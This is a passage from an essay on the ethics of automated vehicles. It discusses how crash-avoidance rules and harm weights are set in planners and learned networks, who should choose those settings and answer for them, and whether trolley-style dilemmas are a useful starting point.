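Good moral judgement depends on the details of a situation, and nobody can list in advance every detail that might matter. Software follows a procedure that people fixed beforehand, so it seems unable to replace moral judgement. Woollard discussed this problem in a 2017 talk, *Driverless Cars and Ethics Without Algorithms*. The problem remains when developers train a network instead of writing rules, because the network's weights are usually fixed before an emergency occurs, even though it needs no list of principles.

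Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, offer a partial answer. They accept that no single ethical theory is enough, and propose writing a few firm duties as constraints and other aims as costs. Their starting point is an ordinary steering formula:

J = C1 × Σ e(i)² + C2 × Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the car's distance from its intended path at moment i, δ is the steering angle, and C1 and C2 are weights. The controller chooses the steering that makes J smallest. A large C2 makes the ride smoother but lets the car drift further from its path. That trade-off is harmless, but Gerdes and Thornton do not want to treat a collision in the same way, as something a million times more costly than a turn of the wheel. Such unequal weights can make the controls behave erratically, and they hide the fact that avoiding a collision should come first. They propose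 three rules:

1. The car should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding the collision would break the first rule.
3. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding the collision would break one of the first two rules.

To follow these rules, the car only has to recognise what kind of thing is in front of it, not estimate injuries. Gerdes and Thornton acknowledge that the rules sometimes lead to a worse overall outcome, for example when a car causes serious property damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury. They think people may accept that in return for a clear priority on human life.

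This scheme mostly penalizes breaking traffic laws rather than forbidding it. In one simulation, an obstacle blocks the car's lane. If the lane markings are strict constraints, the car stops and stays there. If crossing them is only penalized, the car can go round when nothing is coming.

When every option breaks a rule, Gerdes and Thornton turn the constraints into very large penalties, so the method again depends on weights in exactly the cases where people disagree most. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for each metre by which the car intrudes on a pedestrian's space, and 100 for each metre by which it intrudes on another vehicle's. Clipping a pedestrian by 10 centimetres adds a penalty of 100, while running 2 metres into a parked car adds 200. The car therefore clips the pedestrian, although the pedestrian rule has priority. Engineers can prevent this by solving the problem in stages, first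 minimising any violation of the pedestrian rule and only then considering the vehicle rule.

However, giving one rule strict priority works poorly when the car is uncertain. If avoiding pedestrians always came first, the car would accept a guaranteed crash with another vehicle to remove a one-in-a-million chance of touching a pedestrian. Someone therefore has to decide how likely a collision with a pedestrian must be before the rule applies, and that threshold is another parameter.

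The three rules do not settle the three-car case either, because both possible crashes are between vehicles. Gerdes and Thornton describe the car's responsibility as not starting a collision, which would favour braking hard. They note that a car might avoid its own accident but cause other vehicles to collide. They suggest that communication and suitable constraints could prevent this, but these measures work only if every vehicle has enough room to stop.

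An advantage of deciding in advance is that engineers have months to make a choice that a driver must make in a second or two. Davnall concludes that designers cannot claim the leniency that the law gives to someone who had to make a snap decision. Designers can also revise their decisions. *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018) used two rounds of value-sensitive design, a method that brings ethical values into technical choices, to develop speed controllers for a car approaching a pedestrian who might cross. The controllers set braking and acceleration according to the estimated chance that the pedestrian will cross, and Thornton tested them in a real car on a closed course.

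The objection therefore still applies to situations that nobody foresaw, and it is stronger against a learned network than against a planner. A planner can enforce a constraint directly whenever some option satisfies it, but training usually teaches a network to respect a constraint only approximately or on average, as in Li and Okhrin's experiments. To enforce a firm duty, engineers would have to add a separate filter that checks the network's commands.

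### Who chooses the setting, and who answers for it

Engineers have no special authority to decide whose injury matters more, but calling a harm weight a parameter can make it sound like a technical setting like tyre pressure, which they should choose because they know best. If they set it in private, they make a political choice for people who had no say, and those people may not know whom to hold responsible after a crash.

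One proposal is to let the user decide. Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues suggest an "ethical knob" that each user can set to a preferred balance, and Jason Millar argues that a car should act as a proxy for its owner's moral views. *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (Nyholm, 2018) reviews both ideas and cites Patrick Lin, who calls owner-chosen settings a "terrible idea" because some people might choose racist ones. Gogoll and Müller's prisoner's dilemma argument for a compulsory setting also counts against the knob.

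Even a generous owner can impose harm on others. In the earlier example with a light car 3 following too closely, car 2 brakes hard when all harms are weighted equally. If its owner turns the knob towards altruism until the weight on their own safety falls below 0.5, car 2 brakes gently and hits car 1. Both the owner and the people in car 1 then suffer more, though the people in car 1 never agreed to it.

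Nyholm suggests a compromise in which everyone's car must stay within certain limits but owners may choose to be more altruistic than the rules require. The three-car example suggests adding the condition that owners may accept more risk to themselves only if this does not increase anyone else's. That would allow some generous choices near pedestrians but would often rule them out in a line of traffic.

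Owner-chosen settings could make it easier to hold owners responsible for what their cars do. Otherwise there may be a responsibility gap:

1. A machine cannot be morally responsible for a crash.
2. A person is responsible only for what they can control.
3. Nobody controls exactly what an automated car does in an emergency.
4. So nobody is responsible for the crash.

The third step is too quick. Woollard describes Nyholm's reply that a machine works under people's supervision if they can adjust its settings and switch it off, so they can be responsible for it in roughly the way that a manager is responsible for a subordinate's work. Control over the policy is enough for some kinds of responsibility. A company decides how to train and test a network, where to use it and when to withdraw it, so it can be responsible for those decisions even if it could not have predicted a particular crash.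 A passenger who only chose the destination is responsible for much less.

Nyholm recounts that Google admitted partial responsibility when one of its cars hit a bus in 2016, whereas Tesla denied all responsibility after a fatal crash the same year, though both promised technical changes. Giving control back to a human at the last moment would not settle who is responsible. Gerdes and Thornton ask whether it is ethical for a car to do this when it predicts a crash, since the person may have been doing something else and may not have time to understand the situation.

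The most promising answer to the political objection is to justify the weights in public. In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander would extend the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. They think it is important to identify the ethical principles behind a car's decisions and address informed consent and the acceptance of risk. Johannes Himmelreich, whom Nyholm discusses, goes further and wants a political process for finding principles that people with different moral views can share.

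Engineers could still enter the result of such a process as a number, so the objection applies only to setting the parameter in private. An explicit weight makes public justification easier, since a company with a learned network may otherwise have only test results to publish. An adjustable setting would be harder to build, because engineers would have to train the network to respond to it and then test the network across the setting's whole range.

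### Whether crash dilemmas are the wrong place to start

Many critics think the debate starts from the wrong kind of case. Nyholm summarises three reasons that he and Jilles Smids gave in 2016 for not relying heavily on the trolley problem. They argued that trolley cases leave out most of what matters in real traffic, set aside moral and legal responsibility, and treat outcomes as certain, although the people who program a car have to deal with risks. Kamm adds that everyone in a standard trolley case is equally innocent, whereas someone in a real crash may have caused the danger.

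Himmelreich makes the more practical objection that a car going too fast to avoid a crash will not have time to make a meaningful choice. That may be true of some crashes, but not of the three-car example, where a crash is certain however car 2 brakes. If car 2 brakes gently, it hits car 1 about 1.8 seconds after it starts braking, according to a separate calculation from the same figures, which is enough time for its software to adjust the brakes many times.

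Davnall argues that a car should brake as hard as it can in a straight line, because swerving sharply makes it likely to lose control. If she is right, many of the best-known dilemmas disappear. But she limits the argument to cases with a single vehicle and acknowledges that other vehicles complicate it. When another car is close behind, there is also a choice about how hard to brake. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, braking as hard as possible caused the most total harm.

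Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends trolley dilemmas by comparing them to the ideal gas law, which describes no actual gas exactly but is still useful in physics. A simplified case can show which features matter morally even if it never happens. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, similarly compares trolley cases to laboratory experiments rather than models of traffic. They are meant to explain why two similar cases seem to call for different answers.

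Davnall doubts that the outcomes can be separated from the risk in this way. Derek Parfit recommended asking first what would be right if all the facts were known, and only then how to deal with uncertainty. In the stadium example, however, the main moral question is how much risk to accept, and Parfit's first step leaves that question out. In *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, Königs (2022) draws a different lesson from the trolley debate, that people should rely less on their intuitions about particular cases and more on general moral judgements.

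Keeling's defence works for identifying which moral considerations matter, but not for setting a parameter's value. The hospital case gives some reason to think that a car should not run over one person to save another, but it doesn't help us decide whether a 2 percent chance of hitting a pedestrian justifies braking hard in front of a motorcyclist.

Concentrating on dilemmas can also make a learned policy worse. Behrends and Basl (2022), in *Trolleys and Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the debate rests on a mistaken assumption about the technology. As Woollard summarises their point, engineers have to choose what to focus on in training, and teaching a car to handle trolley cases well may make other parts of the system worse. Suppose extra training halves the harm in a dilemma that occurs once in ten million trips, but increases the harm by 1 percent in an emergency that occurs once in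 a thousand. If the two situations are equally harmful, the training does 200 times as much harm as it prevents. This is less of a problem for a planner, because engineers can add a rule for a rare case without changing how the car behaves in others.

Nyholm also discusses how the novelist Dorothy Allison responded to a dilemma about whether a lifeboat should rescue five people or one. She refused to choose and asked why there were not more lifeboats. The equivalent question here is why three vehicles were driving a quarter to half a second apart. That is a better question for a designer to start with, but the designer still has to settle the trade-off for cases where somebody else has closed the gap.

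### The proposal to leave ethics out

Some people conclude from the difficulty of these questions that a carmaker should treat the car as a product, obey the law, make the car as safe as possible and leave moral theory alone. Filippo Santoni de Sio, whose work Nyholm describes, suggests relying on existing legal reasoning about emergencies, including the doctrine of necessity, which concerns when an emergency can excuse an otherwise unlawful act. John Harris also prefers slow legal and moral deliberation to people's immediate reactions to cartoons of crashes.

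This proposal has advantages, since courts and legislatures have more authority than engineers and most improvements in braking help everyone. But current law does not specify whether car 2 should spare car 1 or car 3. "As safe as possible" also needs a definition, because counting collisions and adding up harm led to opposite conclusions about Wang and colleagues' unfinished network.

Evans and colleagues agree that machines make no moral decisions, but they think ethics is still necessary. They imagine a coffee machine that decides for itself whom to serve, and serves young men but never old women. The machine has no opinion about either group, yet it discriminates, and its designers have to prevent that. A car can likewise favour some road users without having any concept of fairness.

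Claims to safety seem to compete in normal driving too, not only in abnormal situations. A car that leaves less room for cyclists to save its passengers time increases the cyclists' risk even if it never hits one. The view that a car can normally satisfy everyone's claim at once therefore seems too optimistic. Whether a car uses a planner or a neural network, its maker has to decide how much room it leaves, even if the maker follows the law and describes the result only as "safe".
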